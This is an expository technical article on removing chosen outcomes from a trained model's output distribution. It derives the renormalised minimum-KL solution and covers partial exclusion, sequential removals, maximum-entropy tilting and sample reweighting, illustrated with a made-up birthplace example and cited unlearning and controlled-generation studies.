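# Removing chosen outcomes from a trained model's probability distribution

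## Outcomes, probabilities and unlearning

A trained machine-learning model typically assigns a probability to each answer it could produce, and the software around it picks either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. The people who run the model sometimes need to remove particular answers, such as a person's phone number or a passage from a copyrighted novel. They usually want everything else to stay the same.

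The base distribution p gives the probabilities that the trained model assigns to outcomes before any are removed, and the excluded set E contains the outcomes that the updated model should no longer produce. Many distributions give E a probability of zero, and the natural choice among them is the one closest to p. Under the most common measure of closeness, this is the renormalised distribution, in which the excluded probabilities are zero and the rest scale up by the same factor so that they sum to one. This may not be what the person asking for the removal wanted, because researchers use the word "unlearning" for several different requests.

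### What the probabilities range over

A classifier has the simplest outcomes. Given a photograph, it spreads a total probability of 1 over a fixed list of labels such as cat, dog and horse. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that unlearning may change a classifier's answer for one photograph from cat to dog but generally doesn't change the list of possible answers. An excluded set is part of this list, so its members can be written out in full.

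A language model works with tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A whole text is an outcome too. Its probability is a product, with one factor for each token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

where x is the prompt and y is a reply of T tokens. If a model gives the fragment "Islam" a probability of 0.15 as the start of a reply, and then gives "abad" 0.80, the reply "Islamabad" has probability 0.12. No table could hold all the whole texts: a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. One can compute the probability of any single text by multiplication, but an excluded set such as "every text that reveals this address" has members that nobody has ever written down.

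The outcomes of an image generator are whole pictures. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and for many generators even the probability of a single picture is hard to compute, although drawing samples is easy. Excluding a single picture has almost no effect, since a copy that differs in one pixel is a different outcome. The excluded set has to be a whole region, such as all pictures that show Spiderman, and someone has to decide where the region ends.

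### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a typical classifier or language model produces one real number per outcome, a logit, which may be negative or well above 1. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_i is the logit of outcome i, and τ is the temperature, a positive number whose lower values sharpen the distribution. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with logits of 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. At temperature 0.5 the probability of c falls to about 0.002.

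Softmax gives every outcome some probability at any temperature, however low its score, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. To reduce c's probability to one in a million at temperature 1, its logit would have to drop from 0 to about −10.5. Each further thousandfold reduction would require a drop of another 6.9, and the probability would reach zero only at a logit of minus infinity. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) likewise notes that softmax gives one outcome a probability of exactly 1 only if all the other scores tend to minus infinity.

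Other functions do return exact zeros. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed one that picks the probability vector at the smallest Euclidean distance from the vector of scores. In effect, it subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any negative results to zero. For scores of 3, 2 and 0, it returns exactly 1, 0 and 0. Exact zeros cause a problem in training. If a model gives probability zero to a label that appears in the data, the likelihood of the entire training set is zero, so Martins and Astudillo constructed a new loss function. Language models have mostly kept softmax, but anyone who needs an exact zero can impose it outside the network by setting a logit to minus infinity before the softmax step.

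Whether an answer appears also depends on decoding, the rule for picking a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it never produces a second-ranked token with probability 0.3, which plain sampling would pick about three times in ten. A test that uses only greedy decoding can therefore make an answer look removed when it has only dropped to second place.

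### KL divergence in its two directions

"Closest to p" needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions q and p over the same outcomes,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p),

with the sum running over all outcomes and 0 log 0 counting as 0. It is the average, under q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It equals zero when q and p agree and is positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order matters. Reverse KL has the distribution that one is choosing or training in first place; forward KL has it in second place.

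Suppose p gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and a candidate q gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms:

- reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511
- forward KL: KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The difference between forward and reverse KL becomes decisive when q gives zero probability to an outcome that p allows. Suppose p gives "yes" probability 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while q gives them 0 and 1. Reverse KL is then ln(1/0.1), about 2.30, but forward KL is infinite because it contains the term 0.9 ln(0.9/0). Forward KL is infinite for every distribution that excludes something p allows, so it cannot rank such distributions against each other, whereas reverse KL can.

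Both directions of KL divergence are used in practice. Ordinary classifier training minimises forward KL. Martins and Astudillo write the loss as KL(q‖softmax(z)), where q is now the fixed target and training adjusts the softmax output. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability minus the target's. For an outcome whose target is zero, the gradient therefore equals the outcome's current probability and shrinks with it, so training moves the probability towards zero but never reaches it. Reverse KL appears in a penalty that many unlearning methods add to protect unrelated behaviour. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write this penalty as the divergence between the next-token probabilities of the updated model and those of the original, with the updated model first.

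Both directions of the KL divergence are f-divergences, which have the form Σ p f(q/p) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL(q‖p), and f(t) = −log t gives KL(p‖q).

### A running example

One invented case will serve throughout. Somebody asks a language model where a certain person was born, and the model assigns these probabilities to its answers:

| Answer | Probability |
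|---|---|
| Karachi | 0.60 |
| Lahore | 0.20 |
| Islamabad | 0.12 |
| Multan | 0.06 |
| Quetta | 0.02 |

The answer to remove is Karachi, which may be false or may be true but private. The calculation is the same either way. The excluded set E contains only Karachi, so p(E) = 0.60. For now, we treat each city as one outcome, however many tokens its name takes, and assume the model has no other answers.

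### Three requests under one name

An instruction to make the model forget Karachi could mean that the model should never output Karachi in reply to this question, which this report calls output exclusion. It could also mean that the model should behave as if it had never trained on certain documents about the person, which is data deletion. Or it could mean that nobody should be able to recover the birthplace from the model by any means, which is knowledge erasure.

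Data deletion is the oldest of these in the unlearning literature. Much of the early work responded to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers and researchers still dispute how far the article applies to trained models. In data deletion, the forget set is the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is all the other training data. The standard of success is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

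Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so two retraining runs give slightly different models. The formal definition therefore compares distributions over models. Exact unlearning, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it, requires the updated model to have the same distribution as the retrained one. Since that is rarely attainable for large models, most work accepts an approximation. A common version sets two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires that for any set S of possible models

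Pr[updated model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no probability may differ by more than about 10.5 per cent. One can apply the comparison to the weights or only to the outputs. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, call closeness in the weights strong unlearning and closeness in the outputs weak unlearning, and they warn that the weak kind guarantees nothing about the model's internal parameters.

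A 2023 competition tested unlearning on a small network and a set of face images. Entrants had to turn one trained model into 512 unlearned versions that matched 512 retrained models, which the organisers kept secret. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, reports scores of about 0.19 for the retrained models, 0.12 for the winning entry and 0.06 for a simple baseline. The winning entry scored well below the retrained models even though the network was small and the forget set was known exactly.

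Data deletion removes only what the model would not have learned without the forget set, which can be very little. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model can learn to repeat that label, but a model that never trained on the photograph would not call the cat a chair, so deletion changes the answer. If the photograph is an ordinary one with the right label, a model retrained without it still recognises the cat because of the other cat photographs in the retain set, so the updated model should recognise it too.

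A model may satisfy a data-deletion requirement and still produce the output someone wanted removed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often this happens. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of them word for word. Much of this was because the filter defined a passage so narrowly that near-duplicates and shorter fragments stayed in the data. With a filter that also caught partial matches, the share fell to about 1 per cent. Some of the remaining passages were predictable, such as runs of counting.

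Bogen and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a company retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps the records of many similar people. When a user puts the patient's address and demographic details in the prompt, the model infers the patient's health from those similar people's records.

Excluding outputs can fail to delete the influence of training data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that trained on mathematical reasoning examples without permission. A developer could block its answers to every question in that dataset, but the model would still use the skill it gained from the examples to solve other problems. Excluding too much output can also be a failure, because a model retrained without the deleted material may still give partly correct answers about it. A model that refuses all such questions therefore doesn't match the retrained reference.

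Knowledge erasure goes beyond both because it concerns what someone could extract with effort, for example by manipulating the network's internal activations. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tried this on image classifiers with 12 unlearning methods and restored much of the supposedly lost information for most of them.

Existing proposals for standardising the vocabulary conflict. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion with a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining", and use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set holds only some examples of it. They compare the result with a model that never trained on any instance of the concept, so this is still data deletion, but of a larger and often unknown set of data. Researchers also classify the methods differently.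 Ren and colleagues list gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on the forget set, among the methods intended to remove knowledge, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as output suppression. Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention, and they concede that many removal methods may work as suppression in practice.

Choosing the closest distribution that avoids E directly satisfies a request for output exclusion, because it needs only p and E. It achieves data deletion only if a model retrained without the forget set would give E zero probability and keep the other outcomes in the same proportions as before. That seems unlikely for the birthplace question. A model that had never read about this person, but could tell from the name or the prompt that the person came from Pakistan, would probably still give Karachi substantial probability because it is the country's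 largest city. Knowledge erasure requires the still stronger assumption that the output probabilities on the tested prompts cover everything anyone could extract from the network.

Even output exclusion doesn't specify where Karachi's 0.60 should go. Two ways of reassigning it both satisfy the instruction. Lahore could receive all of it, which would raise Lahore to 0.80 and leave Quetta at 0.02, or the four remaining cities could share it equally, which would raise Quetta to 0.17.

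## Setting excluded outcomes to zero and renormalising

A model that answered Quetta every time would also satisfy the request for output exclusion. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, note that a model that only ever produces one permitted text meets its constraint trivially. The request needs a second condition, that the new distribution stay as close as possible to p:

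minimise KL(q‖p) over all distributions q with q(E) = 0.

### The derivation

The renormalised distribution r gives every outcome in E probability zero and every other outcome y probability p(y)/(1 − p(E)). These probabilities sum to one because the base probabilities of the outcomes outside E total 1 − p(E).

Now take any distribution q that gives E zero. For an outcome y outside E, p(y) equals (1 − p(E)) × r(y), and therefore

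log(q(y)/p(y)) = log(q(y)/r(y)) − log(1 − p(E)).

The last term is the same for every outcome. Averaging both sides under q gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖r) − log(1 − p(E)).

Only the KL(q‖r) term depends on q. It is never negative and equals zero only when q = r, so r is the unique minimiser, with KL(r‖p) = −log(1 − p(E)). Kim and colleagues give the same proof for whole texts.

Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied the general problem of finding which distribution in a set is closest to a given one in reverse KL. He called this closest distribution the I-projection, and it is also known as the information projection. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, it has at most one closest member. The distributions that give E zero probability form a convex set, because any mixture of them also gives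 E zero probability.

In the running example, 1 − p(E) is 0.40, so renormalising multiplies every remaining probability by 2.5. The table compares this method with the two other ways of reassigning Karachi's probability. KL divergence is measured in nats (natural logarithms).

| Answer | Base | Renormalised | All to Lahore | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lahore | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
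| Islamabad | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Multan | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Quetta | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| KL from base | 0 | 0.916 | 1.109 | 1.042 |

The model that always answers Quetta would have a KL divergence of 3.91 nats from the original model. The minimum divergence depends only on p(E), the total probability of the excluded outcomes, so it is 0.916 nats whether we remove Karachi or six hundred outcomes of probability 0.001 each. Removing Quetta alone would require a divergence of at least 0.020 nats, and renormalising would multiply the probability of each other answer by about 1.02.

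Setting Karachi's logit to minus infinity produces this distribution, because its exponential becomes zero in the softmax sum and all the other probabilities grow by the same factor.

The answer depends on measuring closeness by KL. Under Euclidean distance, the measure behind sparsemax, the closest distribution without Karachi divides Karachi's probability equally among the other cities. This adds 0.15 to each, which multiplies Quetta's probability by 8.5 but Lahore's by only 1.75. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, removing a token of probability 0.60 this way would add 0.000012 to each of the others, so nearly all of the 0.60 would go to tokens that make no sense in that place.

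### Allowing a small remainder

Forward KL is infinite for all three ways of removing Karachi, so it cannot be used to choose among them. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) gives this as a reason for defining its target by reverse KL. The problem does not arise if the excluded set keeps a small probability ε, which is also more realistic for a network with a softmax output.

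The requirement is now q(E) = ε, with ε between 0 and 1. Write p_in for the base distribution restricted to E and rescaled to sum to one, p_out for the same thing outside E, and q_in and q_out likewise. The divergence then splits into four terms:

KL(q‖p) = ε log(ε/p(E)) + (1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/(1 − p(E))) + ε KL(q_in‖p_in) + (1 − ε) KL(q_out‖p_out)

The top two terms contain only ε and p(E), so the requirement fixes them. The other two are zero when q keeps the base model's probability ratios between outcomes in E and between outcomes outside E. The minimiser therefore multiplies the base model's probabilities by ε/p(E) for outcomes in E and by (1 − ε)/(1 − p(E)) for all others.

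If Karachi's probability is capped at 0.1, Lahore, Islamabad, Multan and Quetta rise to 0.45, 0.27, 0.135 and 0.045, and the new distribution's KL divergence from the base model is 0.551 nats. When E has several members, their probabilities are all scaled down by the same factor. Suppose the combined probability of Karachi and Lahore is capped at 0.1. The base model gave Karachi three times the probability of Lahore, so Karachi gets 0.075 and Lahore 0.025, while Islamabad, Multan and Quetta rise to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09.

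Every f-divergence, Σ p f(q/p) with f convex, is minimised by the same distribution. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Weight each outcome in E by p(y)/p(E). The average of q/p over E is then ε/p(E), so the outcomes in E contribute at least

p(E) × f(ε/p(E))

to the sum, and they contribute exactly that when q/p is constant across E. The same argument works outside E. If f is strictly convex, a constant ratio on each side is the only way to reach the minimum.

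For each positive ε, the two directions of KL therefore select the same distribution but give different divergences. With Karachi at 0.1, forward KL is 0.751 nats and reverse KL is 0.551. With Karachi at one in a million, forward KL is about 7.6 nats. It grows without limit as ε approaches zero, while the selected distribution approaches the renormalised one. At ε = 0, an f-divergence can select a distribution only if f(0) is finite. The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², meets that condition. With Karachi strictly excluded, its minimum is 1.5, and it selects the same 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

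The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is an f-divergence whose f is convex but not strictly convex. All three ways of removing Karachi give a total variation distance of 0.60 from the base distribution. The renormalised distribution still minimises this distance, but so does any other distribution that moves Karachi's probability to the remaining cities without lowering any city's probability.

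### Conditioning on the exclusion

The renormalised distribution is also the base distribution conditioned on the outcome being outside E, since the conditional probability of an outcome y outside E is p(y)/(1 − p(E)). If someone draws 1,000 answers from the original model and throws away every Karachi, about 400 remain, of which about 200 are Lahore and about 20 are Quetta.

Conditioning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of permitted outcomes, which Kim and colleagues consider the main appeal of this target distribution. In their example, the base model assigns the sentence "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences satisfy the constraint, the true one remains 100 times as likely. Zhang and colleagues' procedure, Targeted Negative Training, changes the model's weights. They conclude that when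 the constraint is strict, it has the same target distribution as methods that use Bayes' rule to steer a model while it generates text.

Philosophers connected conditioning with minimum KL long before language models, in a debate about how people should revise their beliefs. P. M. Williams argued in 1980 that someone who learns something new should adopt the probabilities that contain the least information relative to the old ones, which means minimising reverse KL. Ordinary conditioning is then the special case in which the person learns that some event has happened. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, called this presentation persuasive but objected to the general rule, using the case of a message that fixes the odds between two possibilities. The objection doesn't apply to a plain exclusion, because minimising KL and conditioning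 agree there.

The version with a remainder ε has its own counterpart in that debate. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, discuss a rule that philosophers call Jeffrey's rule. Divide the outcomes into groups E₁, E₂ and so on, assign each group a new probability P*(Eᵢ), and leave the conditional probabilities within each group alone:

P*(A) = Σ P(A | Eᵢ) × P*(Eᵢ)

Diaconis and Zabell illustrate it with three trials that each give 0 or 1. Someone who considers the order irrelevant, both before and after changing their mind, only needs new probabilities for the number of ones. If they now assign probability 0.6 to getting exactly one 1, then 001, 010 and 100 get 0.2 each. Lowering Karachi to 0.1 is Jeffrey's rule with two groups, and strict exclusion is the case where one group's new probability is zero.

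Diaconis and Zabell state that the rule is valid only if the conditional probabilities within each group stay the same. For a removal request, the reason for the request must therefore give no information about which of the other answers is correct, but it often does. Suppose an archivist rules out Karachi because the birth record comes from a small town. The record also counts against Lahore, the second-largest city in Pakistan, but conditioning on "not Karachi" ignores that and raises Lahore's probability to 0.50. Removal by retraining can also break the condition. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found that when image classifiers are retrained without one class, they shift probability disproportionately towards similar classes.

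The reason for removing Karachi also affects whether any remaining answer can be correct. If Karachi is false, one of the four remaining answers may be right. If Karachi is true and was removed for privacy, every remaining city is wrong, and the renormalised model will output one of them with the same relative odds as before. It can output "I don't know" only if the base model already gave that reply some probability.

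### Several exclusions in sequence

Removal requests seldom arrive all at once, but the order of removal doesn't affect the final distribution. If the operator removes Karachi first, Lahore stands at 0.50. Removing Lahore then doubles the remaining probabilities, to 0.60 for Islamabad, 0.30 for Multan and 0.10 for Quetta. If the operator removes Lahore first, the other probabilities are multiplied by 1.25, which raises Karachi to 0.75. Removing Karachi then multiplies the remaining probabilities by 4, which gives the same values. Both orders are equivalent to dividing the base probabilities of the three remaining cities by their total, 0.20.

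The order of removal also doesn't affect the total of −ln(remaining probability), taken at each step before renormalising. Removing Karachi and then Lahore gives 0.916 and 0.693 nats, while removing Lahore and then Karachi gives 0.223 and 1.386. Both pairs add up to 1.609, which is −ln 0.20, the value for removing the two cities together. An operator can therefore keep adding to one list of exclusions and ignore when each one was added.

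An operator can also remove an outcome in stages. If the operator first lowers Karachi to 0.1, the other answers have probabilities of 0.45, 0.27, 0.135 and 0.045. Excluding Karachi then raises them to 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the same values as excluding it in one step. Once Karachi's probability is zero, rescaling cannot restore it, and the original 0.60 cannot be recovered from the new distribution. Anyone who may have to reverse an exclusion therefore needs to keep the base model.

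Zhang and colleagues contrast this with training on examples of wanted text, where the order generally matters. An unwanted token has a known target probability of zero, but a single example of a wanted token isn't enough to determine whether its probability should be 0.3 or 0.9.

Reducing outcomes one at a time to nonzero targets can push earlier ones off target. Suppose both Karachi and Lahore must end at 0.1. Setting Karachi to 0.1 leaves Lahore at 0.45. Setting Lahore to 0.1 then multiplies everything else by about 1.64, which raises Karachi to 0.164. Strictly excluded outcomes stay at zero because rescaling zero gives zero. For nonzero targets, one can repeat the adjustments in turn. Csiszár proved that, with finitely many outcomes and linear constraints that the base distribution can be adjusted to meet together, repeatedly projecting onto each constraint in turn converges to the projection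 onto all of them. Here the probabilities converge to 0.1 for Karachi, 0.1 for Lahore, and 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08 for the rest.

### The Pythagorean identity

The cost −log(1 − p(E)) is itself a divergence, KL(r‖p), so the equation from the derivation can be written with three divergences:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖r) + KL(r‖p) for every q with q(E) = 0.

Csiszár called this an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL in place of squared distance. In the geometric analogy, the permitted distributions form a flat floor and p is a point above it. The renormalised distribution r is the point on the floor directly below p, and q is any other point on the floor. The squared distance from p to q is the squared distance from p to r plus the squared distance from r to q.

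The height, 0.916 nats, is the smallest change that any permitted distribution requires. Giving all of Karachi's share to Lahore changes the distribution by 1.109 nats, and the extra 0.193 comes from altering the ratios among the remaining cities.

For a general convex set of permitted distributions, Csiszár proved only that KL(q‖p) is at least as large as the sum on the right. With finitely many outcomes, equality holds when the set is linear, meaning that it contains every probability distribution on the line through any two of its members. The distributions with q(E) = 0 form a linear set, as do those with q(E) = ε.

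When q(E) only has to be at most ε, the divergences don't always add up. Suppose Karachi may have probability at most 0.1. The closest permitted distribution gives Karachi exactly 0.1 and is 0.551 nats from the base distribution. The strictly renormalised distribution is also permitted, and it is 0.105 nats from the closest permitted distribution. Those two divergences sum to 0.656 nats, but the strictly renormalised distribution is 0.916 nats from the base distribution.

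The identity also explains why excluding outcomes one after another gives the same distribution as excluding them all at once. Csiszár used it to show that projecting onto a set and then onto a subset of it gives the same result as projecting directly onto the subset. The distributions that exclude both Karachi and Lahore are a subset of those that exclude Karachi. An exclusion is also an extreme case of a constraint on an average, since it requires a quantity that is 1 outside E and 0 inside it to average exactly 1.

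### When the excluded set holds almost everything

Removing Karachi multiplied the probabilities of the other answers by 2.5. If the base model had given Karachi a probability of 0.999, the factor would be 1,000, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the base model would be 6.91 nats. Suppose the remaining 0.001 consists of Lahore at 0.0004, Islamabad at 0.0003, "Kurrachee" at 0.0002 and Multan at 0.0001. Kurrachee is an old English spelling of Karachi that whoever wrote the excluded set forgot to include. It would appear an average of 0.2 times in 1,000 samples from the base model, and about 200 times in 1,000 samples after the removal.

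Renormalising preserves the ratios among the remaining outcomes, so it adds no relative error. But the base model's ratios among unlikely outcomes may be poor because, as the four-term split above shows, training puts little weight on them. Training minimises forward KL, so if the data give Karachi a probability of 0.999, errors in the ratios among all the other answers have a weight of 0.001 in the training loss. Suppose the two other answers are equally likely in the data, but the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 of the remaining probability. The divergence between those two distributions is 0.511 nats, which adds only about 0.0005 nats to the training loss. Removing Karachi and renormalising raises the weight on this error from 0.001 to 1, so the full 0.511 nats affects the model's answers.

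p(E) is therefore worth checking before anyone relies on the renormalised distribution. If p(E) is 0.60, the model already gave the remaining answers four times in ten. If it is 0.999, answers the model gave only once in a thousand times become its main answers, and ordinary use would rarely have shown whether they were sensible.

If p(E) = 1, the problem has no solution. Every distribution that avoids E puts all its probability on outcomes that have zero probability under the base model, so its reverse KL is infinite, and the formula divides zero by zero. In theory, a softmax never assigns exactly 1 to part of its vocabulary, but rounding can produce it. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 0.999 rounds to 1. Setting the excluded logits to minus infinity avoids the division by zero because the software then sums the surviving exponentials directly, but the resulting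 probabilities still depend entirely on how well the model ranked answers it almost never gave.

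## Maximum-entropy reweighting

After Karachi is removed, the model in the running example gives Lahore a probability of 0.50, Islamabad 0.30, Multan 0.15 and Quetta 0.05. Lahore and Multan are both in the province of Punjab, so 65 per cent of answers name a city there. Suppose the operator wants that share to be 50 per cent. This requirement concerns an average over all the answers, so setting any one answer's probability to zero would be too drastic. Maximum-entropy reweighting makes the smallest change, measured by reverse KL, that gives an average a chosen value.

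### Tilting a distribution

A feature φ assigns a number to each outcome. Here it is 1 for Lahore and Multan and 0 for the other cities, so its average under q, written E_q[φ], is the probability of naming a city in Punjab. The problem is now

minimise KL(q‖p) over all distributions q with E_q[φ] = c.

The method of Lagrange multipliers subtracts each constraint, times an unknown coefficient, from the quantity to be minimised:

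L = Σ q log(q/p) − λ(Σ qφ − c) − μ(Σ q − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero:

log(q(y)/p(y)) + 1 − λφ(y) − μ = 0

Every q(y) is therefore p(y) × exp(λφ(y)) times a constant, and the probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the constant:

q(y) = p(y) exp(λφ(y)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ p(y) exp(λφ(y)).

This operation is called tilting. In a softmax at temperature 1, it amounts to adding λφ to each outcome's logit. To confirm that the tilt is the minimum, take any other distribution q′ with the same average c. Averaging log(q′/p) under q′ gives

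KL(q′‖p) = KL(q′‖q) + λc − log Z(λ),

and only the first term on the right depends on q′. As with exclusion, it is zero only when q′ = q.

When the feature is either 0 or 1, tilting multiplies its odds by exp(λ). The odds of a Punjab answer are 0.65 to 0.35, or 1.857, and a share of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1. So λ = −ln 1.857 = −0.619, and tilting multiplies the probabilities of the two Punjab cities by 0.538 before rescaling. The result agrees with Jeffrey's rule for two groups, and its KL divergence from the original distribution is only 0.047 nats.

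Tilting also works for features with more than two values. Suppose the operator scores cities by size, with 3 for Lahore, 2 for Multan and 1 for Islamabad and Quetta, and wants the average score to fall from 2.15 to 1.6. The solution is λ = −0.680, which roughly halves an answer's weight for each extra point.

| Answer | Karachi removed | Punjab share 0.50 | Average size 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore | 0.50 | 0.385 | 0.231 |
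| Islamabad | 0.30 | 0.429 | 0.541 |
| Multan | 0.15 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| Quetta | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.090 |

In both cases, answers with the same score keep their ratio. Islamabad remains six times as likely as Quetta.

### Finding λ

With more than one feature, or with graded scores, there is usually no formula for λ. It comes instead from the dual problem, which replaces a search over distributions with a search over λ:

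maximise λc − log Z(λ).

The slope of this function is c minus the tilted distribution's average of φ, so it is zero exactly where the constraint holds. The second derivative is minus the variance of φ, so it is never positive. The function is therefore concave, and any local maximum is a global maximum. Its maximum value equals the minimum KL divergence.

Newton's method moves λ by the remaining error in the average divided by the variance. In the Punjab example, the first step from λ = 0 is (0.50 − 0.65)/0.2275, or −0.659. This step overshoots slightly, giving a share of 0.490, and the second step brings λ to −0.619.

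With several features, λ and c become lists of numbers and the exponent becomes λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, prove that a finite solution exists if the required averages lie strictly inside the range that the base model's outcomes can produce. A Punjab share of 0.50 meets this condition, but a share of exactly 0 does not because it lies on the edge of the range.

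A tilt achieves strict exclusion only in the limit. Let φ be 1 for Karachi and 0 for the other cities in the original distribution. Then λ = −2.60 lowers Karachi's probability to 0.1, and λ = −14.2 lowers it to one in a million. As λ → −∞, the probability approaches zero and the tilt approaches the original distribution with Karachi removed and the rest renormalised. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove the equivalent result for language models rewarded for correct answers. Reward training with a KL penalty of strength β targets a tilt that multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(1/β) and then renormalises. As β approaches zero, this target approaches the base distribution with all incorrect answers removed.

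### Reweighting a finite sample

Nobody can add up Z(λ) over every possible text, so the usual substitute is to draw N samples from the base model and choose the λ that maximises λc − log((1/N) Σ exp(λφ(yₙ))). Each sample gets the weight exp(λφ(yₙ)), and the weighted average of any other quantity estimates its average under the tilted distribution. Out of 1,000 answers from the model without Karachi, about 650 would name Punjab cities and get a weight of 0.538 each, and the other 350 would get a weight of 1, giving each group a total weight of about 350.

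Unequal weights make the estimates noisier, and the effective sample size measures by how much:

effective sample size = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single sample dominates. The Punjab example has an effective sample size of 910 from 1,000 samples. Strict exclusion gives weights of 0 and 1, so its effective sample size is the number of samples that survive, about 400 for Karachi. Raising the probability of a rare outcome reduces the effective sample size far more. Raising Quetta from 0.02 in the original distribution to 0.50 would give about 20 samples a weight of 49 each, and the effective sample size would be 78.

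The effective sample size can be high even when the reweighting fails. If an outcome has probability 0.0001, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 samples contain none of it. In that case all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, but no λ can raise the outcome's share above zero. It is therefore necessary to check that the weighted average reaches c.

Imposing many constraints at once causes the same failure. Smith and colleagues simulated a model with k independent features, each present half the time, and required each feature's frequency to be 80 per cent. Using 100,000 samples, they found that the problem usually had no solution once k exceeded 30. Reweighting can raise every feature to 80 per cent only if at least one sample has at least 80 per cent of the features. With 50 features, only about one sample in 100,000 does. When they applied the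 method to protein design with 2,500 samples, they had to cut 99 constraints to 15 before they could compute λ.

### Controlling the proportions in generated text

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, brought strict and average constraints together in a language model. Their target distribution has the form

q(x) ∝ p(x) × 1[x is permitted] × exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)),

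where x is a whole text and the middle factor is 1 for permitted texts and 0 for all others. They rely on a theorem by Csiszár and Paul Shields, which shows that ordinary tilts can approximate this target as closely as one likes. In their tests with average constraints, they therefore treated the strict constraints as tilts too and capped any λ that was heading for infinity.

"A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" tested maximum-entropy reweighting on a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had received further training on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4 per cent of the biographies it generated were about women, and the target was 50 per cent. The paper used weighted samples to estimate λ, the parameter that sets how much extra weight biographies of women receive, and then trained the network towards the reweighted distribution with a policy-gradient method.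 The share of biographies about women rose to about 36 per cent.

A second test set targets for four averages at once, 40 per cent each for science and art and 10 per cent each for business and sports. Science rose from 1.5 to about 20 per cent and art from about 10 to 31.6 per cent. Business fell from 10.9 to 10.2 per cent and sports from 19.5 to 11.9 per cent.

Four further tests combined the two kinds of constraint. Every biography had to belong to one profession, and half had to be about women.

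| Required profession | Its share before | Its share after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

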